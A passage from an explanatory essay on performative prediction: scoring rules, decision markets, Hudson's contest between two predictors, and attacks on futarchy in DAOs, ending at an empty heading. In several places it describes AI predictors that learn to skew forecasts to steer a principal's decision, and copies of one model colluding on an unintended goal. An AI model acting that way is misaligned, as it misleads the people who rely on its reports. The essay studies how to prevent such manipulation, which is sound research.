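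One drawback is slower feedback. If the principal seals one answer in a hundred, it takes a hundred questions to get one score, and nobody can use the sealed answer when it matters. Another is that the answers people can read predict what would happen if nobody read them. Suppose the system says that the chance of a run would be 20% if nobody saw the forecast. If the newspaper prints this and the bank is the one with three fixed points, the true chance becomes 15.8%, which is the number a depositor needs when deciding whether to withdraw money today. A forecast that leaves out its own effect is still the right one for a planner who wants to know how bad an epidemic would get if nobody heeded the warning.

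*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes questions of this kind in its design for a safer AI system, but also notes that if the hypothetical scenario contradicts the data the system learned from, the conditional probability given that scenario is undefined and any answer could appear valid. As a precaution, the paper proposes that a second copy of the system assess whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm.

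### Forecasts with conditions attached

Sometimes no honest forecast exists, because announcing any number makes it wrong. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylised epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and cases soar.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one for each policy. "Many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct whichever policy the government chooses. This works because the forecast affects the epidemic only through the policy, and no hidden factor influences both the policy and the number of cases. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only a diagram of causes and effects, a correct forecast is certain to exist only when the condition, here the policy, blocks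 every path from the forecast to the outcome.

Conditional forecasts work poorly for bank runs. The newspaper could publish one forecast for the case where the central bank guarantees deposits and another for the case where it doesn't, but depositors would read both and react to them directly. To account for their reaction, the forecast would also have to be conditional on what depositors do, which would leave little to predict. Conditional forecasts suit cases where only one identifiable body responds to them.

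Ordinary proper scoring rules may not reward a correct conditional forecast even where one exists, because the forecaster can still gain by steering the decision towards the policy whose outcome is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies, one of which is to tie the forecaster's reward to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker. This requires a known measure of success.

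The other is to stop rewarding predictability. The expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and the forecaster gains by shrinking the first term. The principal can estimate the second term alone from several outcomes that follow the same announcement. If a fraction r of n outcomes are runs, the penalty is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

where the last term corrects for chance variation in r. On average this comes to exactly (f(p) − p)². In the first example, a report of 35% now costs 0.0014 and a report of 40% costs nothing, so honesty is best again, and no conditions are needed. The principal does need at least two independent outcomes for each announcement. That is realistic for daily traffic forecasts, but one bank on one day supplies a single outcome. The penalty is also zero at every fixed point, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

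### Choosing what to announce in a separate step

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates forecasting from choosing what to announce. Its predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, and developers may not reward it, adjust it or select between versions of it based on the effects of its published answers. The predictor still learns to answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely a run would be if the newspaper announced a 30% chance of one.

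A separate program, written in ordinary code that people can inspect, then decides what to release. For the bank with three fixed points, it could try each possible announcement and keep those that would still match the predictor's forecast after publication, which are 10%, 60% and 90%. It would choose among them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the lowest chance of a run. If no announcement matched, it could release the one closest to the resulting forecast. Stable training leaves open which honest forecast the newspaper prints, but here people decide by choosing the rule. They also become responsible for steering depositors, a responsibility an editor may not want.

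The method requires the predictor to model f accurately, even for announcements that no newspaper has ever made. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the training data, but it is unclear how well this would carry over to a real panic. Their paper sets out requirements and a conditional proof of safety, but no working system. The requirements forbid developers from choosing between versions based on how accurate their forecasts proved after release. A company may find this rule hard to follow because its customers pay for accuracy.

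## An adviser whose forecasts decide which action is taken

An energy company can build either a solar plant or a wind farm, and asks an adviser how likely each one is to make a profit. It builds the one with the better forecast, waits for the result, and pays her according to a strictly proper scoring rule. The company can't score her forecast for the other project, because nobody finds out whether that project would have made a profit. She can therefore give an inaccurate forecast for a project without affecting her score for it, as long as the forecast is low enough that the company doesn't build it.

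Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. In their example, which *Joint Scoring Rules* repeats, one option (here called solar) has a 50% chance of success and the other (wind) has a 25% chance. The adviser's score is logarithmic: the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. It is never positive, and a score closer to zero is better.

| What the adviser reports | What the company builds | True chance of a profit | Her expected score |
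|---|---|---|---|
| Solar 50%, wind 25% | Solar | 50% | −0.693 |
| Solar 20%, wind 25% | Wind | 25% | −0.562 |

The adviser does better by understating solar's prospects, which halves the company's chance of a profit. She has no money in wind farms and prefers wind only because its result is easier to predict.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule avoids this problem if the company always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so a correct forecast of failure earns as much as an equally confident, correct forecast of success. With two outcomes, the honest forecaster's expected score G is the same at 25% as at 75%, and because G is strictly convex, it is lowest at 50%. Any project worse than solar would therefore pay the adviser more. Even if forecasts for the other projects may be dishonest, a symmetric rule with a single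 adviser cannot guarantee that the company takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it.

Opening the question to a market doesn't help. In the decision markets Hanson proposed in 1999, each action has its own prediction market, and trades are cancelled in the markets for actions not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues' *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market forecast is a 60% chance that A finishes on time and an 80% chance that B does. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she corrects A's forecast and leaves B's alone, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and under a Brier score on the $1,000 scale she expects $10 for her correction. The market pays for improving on the previous forecast, so she steers the manager towards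 the developer whose forecast she can correct, even though B's result is easier to predict.

The same rule can leave errors in place. If the market overrates A, an expert who lowers A's forecast may cause the manager to hire B, which cancels the trade that would have paid her. Futarchy relies on markets of this kind. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) still describes using such markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

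### Taking every action some of the time

One fix is to give every action some chance of being taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove that a decision market gives experts a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the principal might take any of them. If two experts disagree only about an action that the principal will never take, any given report earns both the same expected pay. The same report is therefore best for both, and at least one of them would have to misstate her beliefs to give it.

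Suppose the company builds its favourite 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time, and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the project it built. If solar is the favourite, she expects

0.9 × (solar score / 0.9) + 0.1 × (wind score / 0.1) = solar score + wind score

The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by changing which project the company prefers. She expects a total score of −1.255 if she reports honestly. If she reports 20% for solar, she expects −1.479, whichever project the company then prefers. Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overworked teaching assistant who marks one randomly chosen question from each exam. If the assistant gives more weight to the questions that are less likely to be marked, students have no reason to neglect them.

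In this example the repair gives the company a 47.5% overall chance of a profit, only slightly below the 50% it would have if it could trust the adviser and well above the 25% it would have if she misled it. The repair does much more harm if a rejected action would be a disaster. The principal can take that action less often, but must then pay more when he does. In a market that would normally pay out at most $250 per action, an action with a 1% chance could require a payment of $25,000. To keep every payment within a budget of $10,000, he might have to give each rejected action a 2.5% chance. With ten actions, he would then take an action other than his favourite up to 22.5% of the time.

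The principal also has to follow the random draw when it selects an action he doesn't prefer. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who hires the slower developer because of a random draw is "simply not credible". The principal doesn't have to announce the probabilities in advance, since experts need only believe that every action has some chance. But they will stop believing this if he always takes the action he prefers. Developers training an AI system on such scores face a similar limit, because an action that the system's users take once in a million decisions provides almost no feedback.

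Traders may find it easier to buy contracts than to report probabilities. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes contracts whose payout is 1 divided by the probability of the action taken. If the company has a 10% chance of choosing wind, a wind contract pays $10 if the company builds the wind farm and it makes a profit. A trader who thinks the wind farm would have a 30% chance of making a profit values the contract at 30 cents, as in an ordinary prediction market. But she gets no refund if the company builds solar, so nine times in ten she loses her stake however good her forecast is.

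### Paying the adviser for results

The company can also drop the symmetry that Othman and Sandholm's theorem assumes. Suppose it asks the adviser to recommend one project and forecast its chance of a profit, and subtracts 1 from her Brier score if the project loses money, the same fine that deterred the power station employee. If she forecasts honestly, her expected score is q², where q is the chance of a profit she believes the project has. That is 0.25 for solar and 0.0625 for wind, so she recommends solar and forecasts a 50% chance of a profit. The company can follow her advice without any random draws.

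Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which one expert gives a recommendation in return for a percentage of the profit, so that she wants what the company wants. This works for any principal who maximises expected value, but it fails for one who would rather toss a coin between two projects than commit to either, because the expert always does at least as well by recommending a single project.

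The company learns less this way than from a full set of honest forecasts. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied which payment rules make an adviser honest in both the recommendation and the forecast. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), their work shows that when an adviser's reports drive the decision, the decision-maker can truthfully elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action. If there are two possible outcomes, the company can work out the probability of success from that number. If the project could make a large profit, a small profit or a loss, many different sets of probabilities give the same expected utility, and the adviser has no incentive to reveal which set is correct.

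A share of the results may also be too small to pay for research. If the adviser gets 5% of the profit, a study that would raise the company's expected profit by $30,000 is worth only $1,500 to her, so she won't pay $2,000 for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* looks for the payment scheme with the smallest worst-case regret when the principal never learns what the experts' information cost them.

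The most serious drawback is that the principal has to put a value on the result. This is easier for a company, which can count its profits, than for a hospital, which would have to weigh deaths against disabilities. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the principal values or the principal's ability to report those values. For example, an adviser paid according to customer satisfaction might recommend a product that makes customers easier to please.

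### Compensating an adviser who has a stake in the decision

So far the adviser has cared only about her score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an adviser who also cares what the principal decides. For example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case he will hire a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor hires it. The mayor can always score the forecast, because his decision doesn't affect the weather, but the kickback gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

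Suppose the mayor hires the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, the forecaster gets a $300 kickback if he does, and he pays her a Brier score on the $1,000 scale. If she believes the chance is 30% and says so, she expects $790 from the mayor. Reporting 41% costs her $12 in expected score but earns her the $300 kickback. Boutilier's solution is to choose the mayor's payment so that it and her benefit from the decision add up to a proper scoring rule. Here the mayor can deduct $300 whenever he hires the hall. Her total income is then the Brier score whether or not he hires it, so she reports 30%.

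The mayor has to know the size of the kickback to deduct it in full, but the forecaster gains by understating it. If she admits to only $300 of a $340 kickback, she gains $40 when he hires the hall. She will therefore misreport whenever her true belief is between 20% and 40%, because pushing the forecast over the threshold then costs her less than $40. Multiplying her pay by ten narrows this range to about six percentage points below the threshold, but the mayor might then have to pay $10,000 for a weather forecast. Boutilier shows that the penalty for misreporting only needs to be steep near the threshold, where a small lie changes the decision.

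Randomising the decision wouldn't remove this motive, because dividing the score by the probability of each action cancels only the interest in the decision that comes from the score. The forecaster would still want the hall to be as likely as possible. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* makes the same point about stakes that are intrinsic to the agent.

### A contest between two predictors

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson keeps the symmetric score and adds a second predictor. Both predictors forecast the result of every action, and each receives its own score for the chosen action minus the other's score. With more than two predictors, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The rewards always sum to zero. If the predictors disagree about an action, the principal acts on the more favourable forecast.

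Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. A predictor cannot change its rival's report, so once the principal has chosen an action, the predictor faces an ordinary proper scoring rule. Any gain from steering the principal towards a more predictable action cancels out.

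In the solar and wind example, a predictor that lies can expect to lose to an honest rival. Suppose the honest forecasts are 50% for solar and 25% for wind, but both predictors say 20% for solar and 25% for wind. The company builds wind and both score zero. If one predictor switches to the honest 50% for solar, the company believes it and builds solar, and that predictor beats its rival by an expected 0.223. If one predictor instead overstates wind at 60%, the company builds wind, and the rival that said 25% wins by an expected 0.253.

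Believing the more favourable forecast ensures that a pessimistic lie gets tested. If the principal believed the less favourable one, a single predictor could rule out the best action by predicting that it would end in disaster. Averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors if the principal maximises expected utility. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may not outweigh the others.

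A predictor has no reason to lie about rejected actions, but its forecasts for them can still be somewhat wrong. Large errors are risky for the predictor, because a rival could persuade the principal to take the action by forecasting a better outcome, and then win on accuracy. A principal who wants reliable forecasts for several actions can choose at random among those he would accept if he knew the truth. He then never has to take a disastrous action, as he sometimes would under Chen and colleagues' scheme.

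Options also need enough detail, because a predictor might use its forecast to influence any choices they leave open. "Build solar", for example, doesn't specify where to build or which panels to buy. A principal with many detailed options can split them into two groups, ask about the best result in each, and repeat the process with the better group. Ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 options, and Hudson proves that the incentives carry over from one round to the next.

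### The intensive-care example

Hudson's motivating example is an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a true risk of 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As in the stylised epidemic, no forecast can be right, because a forecast above 70% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 70% or below leaves the risk at 90%. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors, would push the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that found the forecast with the best expected score would report exactly 70%, so the patient would get no extra care.

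Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, lets the predictor answer honestly but doesn't reward it for doing so. If it honestly reports a risk of 20% with extra care and 90% without, the unit provides the care and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.84 (higher is better). If it instead claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the unit withholds the care and the expected score is 0.91, because the outcome is more certain without the care.

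In the contest, the second predictor can report a 20% risk of death if the patient receives care. The unit acts on this forecast, and a rival that reported 95% loses by an expected 0.56. The patient's risk of death falls from 90% to 20% without anyone having to assign a numerical value to a life.

### Experiments in a toy environment

Hudson's tests of the contest used eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. The simulated principal had randomly generated preferences and was more likely to take an action when the forecast for that action looked better. Hudson deliberately let the training signal pass through the principal's choice, so that a model could learn to manipulate that choice.

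Without the contest, models became most accurate about whichever action the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off. With the contest, both measures of accuracy kept improving, and so did utility. The differences were statistically significant, and the results changed little when Hudson replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier score or restricted the principal to the better half of the actions.

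For models that had already learned to manipulate, the contest worked better than simply removing the incentive when the rival was a slightly different version of the model, which Hudson created by randomly switching off parts of the network. When the rival was an identical copy, the contest had almost no advantage, because the two methods then adjust the model in nearly the same way. These experiments are good evidence that the contest removes an incentive to manipulate when one is present, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce that incentive, because Hudson built it in.

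### Collusion, unequal knowledge and copies

Suppose both hospital predictors claim that extra care would raise the risk to 95%. The unit withholds the care and each predictor scores zero, the same as if both had been honest, so colluding doesn't lower their scores. But either one could gain 0.56 by telling the truth, which is enough to prevent collusion if each cares only about its own score. It may not be enough for two human consultants taking money from the same supplier, or for two AI models that have learned the same unintended goal. Training should end collusion between the models because it rewards whichever one reports honestly, but only if one of them sometimes does so.

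A predictor that knows more than its rival can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose both predictors know that solar has a 50% chance of a profit, but only one knows that wind has a 40% chance, and the other believes it is 10%. If both report honestly, the company builds solar and neither gains. If the better-informed predictor instead reports 51% for wind, the company builds wind. Under the Brier score on the $1,000 scale, that predictor loses $12 by exaggerating while its rival loses $90, so it comes out $78 ahead. Hudson names shared information as an assumption still to relax, and argues that small errors would normally still lead to a nearly optimal choice. But even honest errors do some harm, because a principal who always believes the more favourable forecast will tend to pick actions that someone has overrated.

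Using two copies of one model closes most of the gap in knowledge, and in Hudson's experiments the slightly different versions did not become dishonest. But copies also share blind spots. If both wrongly believe that extra care is useless, neither expects to gain by saying otherwise. Copies are also the most likely to share an unintended goal, so using them addresses unequal knowledge better than it addresses collusion.

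A simpler way to use two advisers is to divide the work between them. One recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting value, and the other forecasts the result of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. Both have reason to be honest even if they know different things. The principal has to commit to the recommendation before reading the forecast, because the second adviser could otherwise influence his choice by making the action look bad.

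Dividing the work looks simpler and more robust than the contest for the energy company, which can count its profits. The hospital's choice is harder. To divide the work, it must put a value on each result, though only on results that occur. The contest doesn't require these values, but the doctors must compare entire sets of possible results for each treatment, and the predictors have an incentive to learn which forecasts look good to the doctors.

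## Futarchy when the author of a proposal can trade on it

Under futarchy the market makes the final choice, whereas a principal who pays an adviser or sets two predictors against each other still decides. Hanson extended his decision markets into this form of government, with the slogan "vote values, but bet beliefs". In the Ethereum Foundation's (2014) explanation for blockchain developers, members of a country, company or charity vote only on a measure of how well it is doing, and prediction markets then pick the policies that best raise that measure.

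Most of the organisations that now use futarchy are DAOs (decentralized autonomous organizations), which run largely on blockchain programs and have no central management. In an ordinary DAO, people who hold its tradable token vote on proposals. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a survey which found that in 17 of 21 DAOs, fewer than ten token holders or delegates had more than half the votes. A DAO that adopts futarchy usually takes the price of its own token as the measure of success, so there is no vote on values. Hanson recalls in *Merkle's Futarchy*, a blog post about a proposed DAO design, that he originally wanted elected representatives to oversee how the measure was defined, and he complains that the newer design dropped many of his precautions.

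### How a proposal passes

Suppose a DAO's token trades at $1 and a member proposes to cut the rewards the DAO pays its users. A program opens two markets. Anyone who deposits a token receives a pass-token and a fail-token. If the proposal passes, each pass-token turns back into an ordinary token and the fail-tokens become worthless. If it fails, the reverse happens. Dollars split in the same way, into pass-dollars and fail-dollars.

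A trader who thinks the cut would make the token worth $1.10 can deposit $1.04 and spend the pass-dollars on one pass-token. If the proposal passes, she owns a token that cost her $1.04. If it fails, her pass-token is worthless, but her 1.04 fail-dollars turn back into the $1.04 she deposited. Every trade in the losing market is undone this way, so nobody has to issue refunds.

After a few days of trading, the program compares the two prices, usually averaged over the trading period so that a last-minute purchase has little effect. The proposal passes if the pass price is higher by a set margin. In the example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a proposal to cut rewards by 70% has a threshold of 3%, so if fail-tokens average $1.00, pass-tokens must average $1.03.

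### Paying $400,000 to receive $1 million

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how a proposal's author could profit by trading on it. A consultant asks a DAO to pay his company $1 million for strategy work that it doesn't need. Traders estimate that a token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. The proposal passes if the price of pass-tokens is 2% above that of fail-tokens, so the consultant offers to buy any number of pass-tokens at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents each. If other traders sell him 10 million, he loses $400,000 on them but receives the $1 million, for a net gain of $600,000.

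He needs about $10.2 million in hand to do this, although he gets most of it back as tokens. If the proposal fails, his purchases are cancelled and he loses only the cost of submitting it. The market was designed for traders without an outside stake like his $1 million.

To make the attack unprofitable, the other traders would have to sell him more than 25 million pass-tokens. How much of the DAO that represents depends on its size. If the payment takes a fraction d of the DAO's value and the threshold is h, the consultant loses h + d on each token, as a fraction of its price, and breaks even when the others sell him

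d / (h + d)

of all the tokens in existence. If the whole 2% fall in price comes from the payment, the DAO has 50 million tokens, and the holders would have to sell him half of them. For a payment worth 1% of the DAO, they would have to sell a third. Raising the threshold to 10% would lower the half to a sixth, but it would also block every useful proposal that added less than 10% to the token's value.

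Holders who dislike the proposal may still not sell. Selling a pass-token means leaving the DAO if the proposal passes, which is a much bigger step than voting no. Someone who believes the token will be worth $1.50 in a year won't sell it at $1.02 just because a consultant is about to take two cents. The attack therefore works best for proposals that do little harm.

The post recommends letting outsiders sell pass-tokens they don't own, which would bring in more opposition. But these short sellers lose money if the proposal is good, and a proposer can exploit this by keeping the details secret. In another of the post's examples, a proposer asks for $750,000 for a confidential package of trading services worth only $150,000. A sceptic who sells a million pass-tokens at $1.02 expects to make $26,000 if the package is bad and lose $60,000 if it is excellent. Even if she thinks there is a 60%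 chance that it is bad, she expects to lose $8,400, so she stays out.

Traders also have little reason to spend money opposing a proposal that looks certain to fail, because their trades in the pass market will probably be cancelled. A contributor to *Votes as buy orders*, a discussion of a related voting scheme, notes that if nobody opposes such proposals, some of them must succeed. One suggested fix is a fee of 1% of the money requested, which would be $10,000 for the consultant. The fee would discourage hopeless proposals, but not one that he expects to get passed at a cost of $400,000.

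### Optional delivery

An honest-looking proposal can contain the same attack. In the post's example, a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership with a digital wallet company. The work would cost him $180,000 and would be worth the $300,000 to the DAO. He again holds the pass price at $1.02. If he skips the work, a token will be worth $0.99, so he loses 3 cents on each pass-token he has bought.

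If sceptics sell him 4 million tokens, skipping the work costs him $120,000, which is less than the $180,000 it would cost to do it, so he takes the money and delivers nothing. If they sell him 10 million, skipping the work would cost him $300,000, so he does it. The tokens are then worth what he paid, and the sceptics were wrong to sell. His costs never exceed $180,000. The DAO gets its partnership only if sceptics sell him more than 6 million tokens.

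Suing the proposer won't help if the proposal let him choose whether to deliver. The fix is to reject proposals that contain no enforceable obligation to deliver, and someone has to read the terms to decide whether they contain one.

### Threats

A proposer can also lower the fail price. Suppose a trading firm that keeps the DAO's token easy to buy and sell wants a $500,000 grant to continue, and the service is worth only $100,000. A token would be worth $0.99 if the DAO paid. With the fail price at $1.00, the pass price would have to reach $1.02, so the proposal would fail. The firm then threatens to withdraw if the DAO refuses, and the fail price drops to $0.965. The pass price now has to reach only $0.9843, so the proposal passes without the firm buying any tokens.

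The prices in this example are correct, because once the firm has made a credible threat, paying is better for the DAO than refusing. The DAO would do better if everyone knew that it never gave in to threats, because then nobody would make them, but it can't commit to that if it always follows the higher price. The firm can also use the threat again next year. Few newcomers can harm a DAO this much, and established firms usually have a reputation to protect, so this attack is rarer than the others.

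The post concludes that reviewers have to screen proposals before trading starts. This is a serious drawback for an organisation that adopted futarchy to avoid trusting anyone, because it would have to trust reviewers not to let their own harmful proposals through or block attempts to remove them.

### Would holders demand a bigger discount?

One commenter in the post's thread considers the problem more theoretical than practical. If a proposal that takes 2% of the DAO's value passes, the commenter argues, holders will expect more like it and mark the token down by much more than 2%. The argument comes from the economist David Friedman, who used it to explain why a country may refuse to pay even a small tribute: once it has paid anything, there is no natural place to stop. The commenter gives the example of a developer who asked an organisation called Kleros to hire him above the market rate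 when it had no open position. Had that proposal passed, the commenter would have sold Kleros's token at a 5–10% discount, although the salary might have cost only 1–2%.

With a discount of that size, the consultant's pass-tokens would be worth $0.90 to $0.95, so he would lose between $700,000 and $1.2 million by buying 10 million of them at $1.02. The discount makes the attack much less attractive, but he still profits overall if his trading loss is at the lower end of that range.

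The post's author answers that the tribute argument doesn't carry over, since the 2% threshold applies to the next proposal however the last one went. A passed attack may also prompt the DAO to tighten its defences. A holder who wouldn't sell below $1.50 still won't sell at $1.02 after lowering that price by 10%. The author finds the tribute argument more persuasive against threats, where a lower pass price can be enough to defeat the proposal. That seems right, although the Kleros example shows that at least some holders think about precedent, and a DAO with many of them would be considerably harder to rob.

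### What a price says about a proposal's effects

Futarchy also has a problem even when nobody behaves strategically. The pass price is an estimate of what the token will be worth if the proposal passes. The DAO wants to know how passing the proposal will affect the token's value, and the two can differ.

*Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a market on Tesla's share price if its board fires Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have also heard a rumour that the board's chair hates Musk and might wreck the company to hurt him. If the board fires Musk, the rumour is probably true, so the price conditional on firing him is low, even though traders think the firing itself would help.

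Handing the decision to the market doesn't remove the gap. Dynomight imagines two coins, each with a market in contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and trades on the other are cancelled. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, it will be flipped and her contract will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back.

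When someone ran this as a real market, and announced beforehand that traders would learn coin B's nature a day before the close, they bid B far above A. The prices were right by the time the market closed, because by then everyone knew. Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version in which, on each day, there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market settles at once and an equal chance that the organiser reveals coin B's nature. Half the time, then, the market settles before anyone knows. Coin B gets flipped in all of those cases, and also whenever the organiser has revealed that it always lands heads. Its fair price before any news is

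0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74

so the market picks coin B over coin A. That mistake costs only one percentage point, but it could be much worse. If coin B had just a 45% chance of heads, it would still trade at 62 cents and beat a coin with a 60% chance.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the market cancels low-priced options. The reasoning is almost the same as in Chen and colleagues' proof about actions that a principal will never take. If an option never goes ahead, bids can't reveal a disagreement about it.

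A commenter objected that the distortion matters only for options that are unlikely to win. A trader can safely overbid for a contract that will probably be cancelled, but not if her own bid would cause the DAO to go ahead. This is a good reason to trust the market's first choice more than its prices for the other options. But the objection doesn't apply to the harder coin example, where news might still cancel the trade after she has bid.

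### Hanson's answer

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He traces the bias to decisions based on new information that arrives after traders set a price. If nothing relevant can arrive between the price and the decision, the bias disappears. He recommends that people with inside information be free to trade, and that the organisation announce the time of a decision just before making it. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. For the coins, traders would choose each day between A, B and waiting.

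These measures work well when the organisation controls the timing of a decision, but a proposer may be able to control when the information arrives. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a proposal to spend $600,000 on an advertising campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will take part. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining. The campaign is worth $1.2 million to the DAO if the exchange joins and only $100,000 if it doesn't, so on average the campaign loses $280,000. But if the news comes out during trading, the proposal will mostly pass when the exchange has joined, so traders price pass-tokens higher. In the post's simplified calculation, the pass price reaches the $1.02 the proposal needs, instead of the $0.99 that would reflect the campaign's average value.

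Hanson's remedy for biased prices is to invite insiders to trade, which helps here only if the insider's trades reveal what he knows. The proposer knows the most about the exchange, but he also wants the campaign to go ahead. The remedy therefore brings in the same person whose purchases were the problem in the consultant's case.

Random decisions remove the bias more reliably. In the post's version, the DAO randomly selects a large share of cases in which it cancels all trades and decides according to the market price. In the rest, it lets the trades stand and decides at random whether to adopt the proposal. A trader can then make or lose money only when the decision did not depend on the price, so she bids according to the effect she expects the proposal to have. The drawback is that the random decisions lead the DAO to adopt some bad proposals and reject some good ones.

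Deciding by lot only rarely makes manipulation very cheap. Suppose trades stand in 1% of cases, and half of those proposals pass. The consultant's purchases then cost him $400,000 only once in 200 attempts, or $2,000 on average, and he still gets his $1 million nearly every time the market advises paying him. An opponent who knew the price was wrong would have to set aside as much money as before for a 0.5% chance that her trade counts. She could set aside less by putting up lottery tickets that pay only in those cases, which should cost about half a cent per dollar of cover. No DAO in the cases below has tried this.

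### Is futarchy a parasite?

A later critique goes further than Dynomight's and claims that futarchy is parasitic on the organisation it governs. It argues that traders' own beliefs about what passing means are enough to bias prices, even without a trick coin or outside news. Suppose a token will be worth $1.50 if the economy does well and $1.00 if it does badly, with equal odds, and someone proposes a bronze statue that would cost 2 cents per token. Traders believe that markets approve statues mostly in good times, so they put the chance of a good economy at 60% if the proposal passes and 40% if it fails.

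The pass price is then 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.50 − 0.02 = $1.28 and the fail price is $1.20, so the statue gets built at the organisation's expense. Conversely, a useful rescue package could fail because passing it would suggest a crisis. Traders have no reason to correct the prices, since anyone who sold pass-tokens for less than $1.28 would lose money on average. They also benefit, because a trader with private information about the economy can concentrate her money on the branch that is likelier to go ahead.

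This shows that such an outcome can sustain itself, but not that it is common. The belief survives only while fresh news about the economy could still change the decision. If everyone could see that the statue would pass, its passing would give traders no information about the economy. The pass price would fall to $1.23, and the fail price would no longer apply to any real case. News that could change the decision is less likely to arrive in a short trading period, and a proposal's own effect can be large enough to outweigh the belief. The argument is strongest for proposals with small effects, considered when the economic outlook is very unclear.

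### Do other traders push the price back?

Hanson's case for futarchy also includes a reply to the consultant. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, he argues that adding manipulators should make prices more accurate on average. A manipulator's trades carry no information about the asset's value, so others can profit by trading against them, and that prospect attracts better-informed traders. The price may still move the wrong way after any particular purchase.

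Hanson and Oprea (2009) worked this out in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, using a model where one trader wants the price to be close to a private target. If the other traders don't know the target, they allow for its average value, so that average has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate by raising the rewards for becoming informed. Models of this kind assume that someone is always ready to take the other side of a trade at a fair price. The argument fails in the consultant's example because the DAO's holders may run out of tokens they are willing to sell.

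A 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson and colleagues supported the model. Traders exchanged an asset worth one of three amounts. Half knew that one of the two wrong amounts was wrong, and the other half knew this about the other, so together they had enough information to price the asset exactly. In some sessions, the experimenters paid part of the group extra for pushing the price up. Prices were about as accurate as they were without these payments, because the remaining traders allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept.

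Evidence from real markets is less reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade in a currency they could convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought enough contracts to raise the price by 5 points in the first group, bought enough to lower it by 5 points in the second, and did nothing in the third. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

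The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points. It was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and still 5.6 after 60 days. Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33% of the push in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose questions also appeared on another forecasting site reversed 47%, perhaps because traders had a second estimate to compare with the price, although the difference from other markets was only weakly significant. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on markets whose currency could be converted into dollars, spending about $16 per market on pushes of 4 points. The raised markets again stayed above the lowered ones for the week or so that they were tracked.

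The Manifold markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Traders also had no reason to suspect a manipulator, while in a DAO everyone knows that the consultant wants his proposal to pass. Both differences suggest that a DAO's prices would recover faster. However, a proposer only needs to hold the price for the trading period, often three days, and he can keep buying. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that a rich trader with a biased view moves the price in proportion to their share of the market's money, and that the effect lasts longer if other traders follow the crowd.

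### MetaDAO's record

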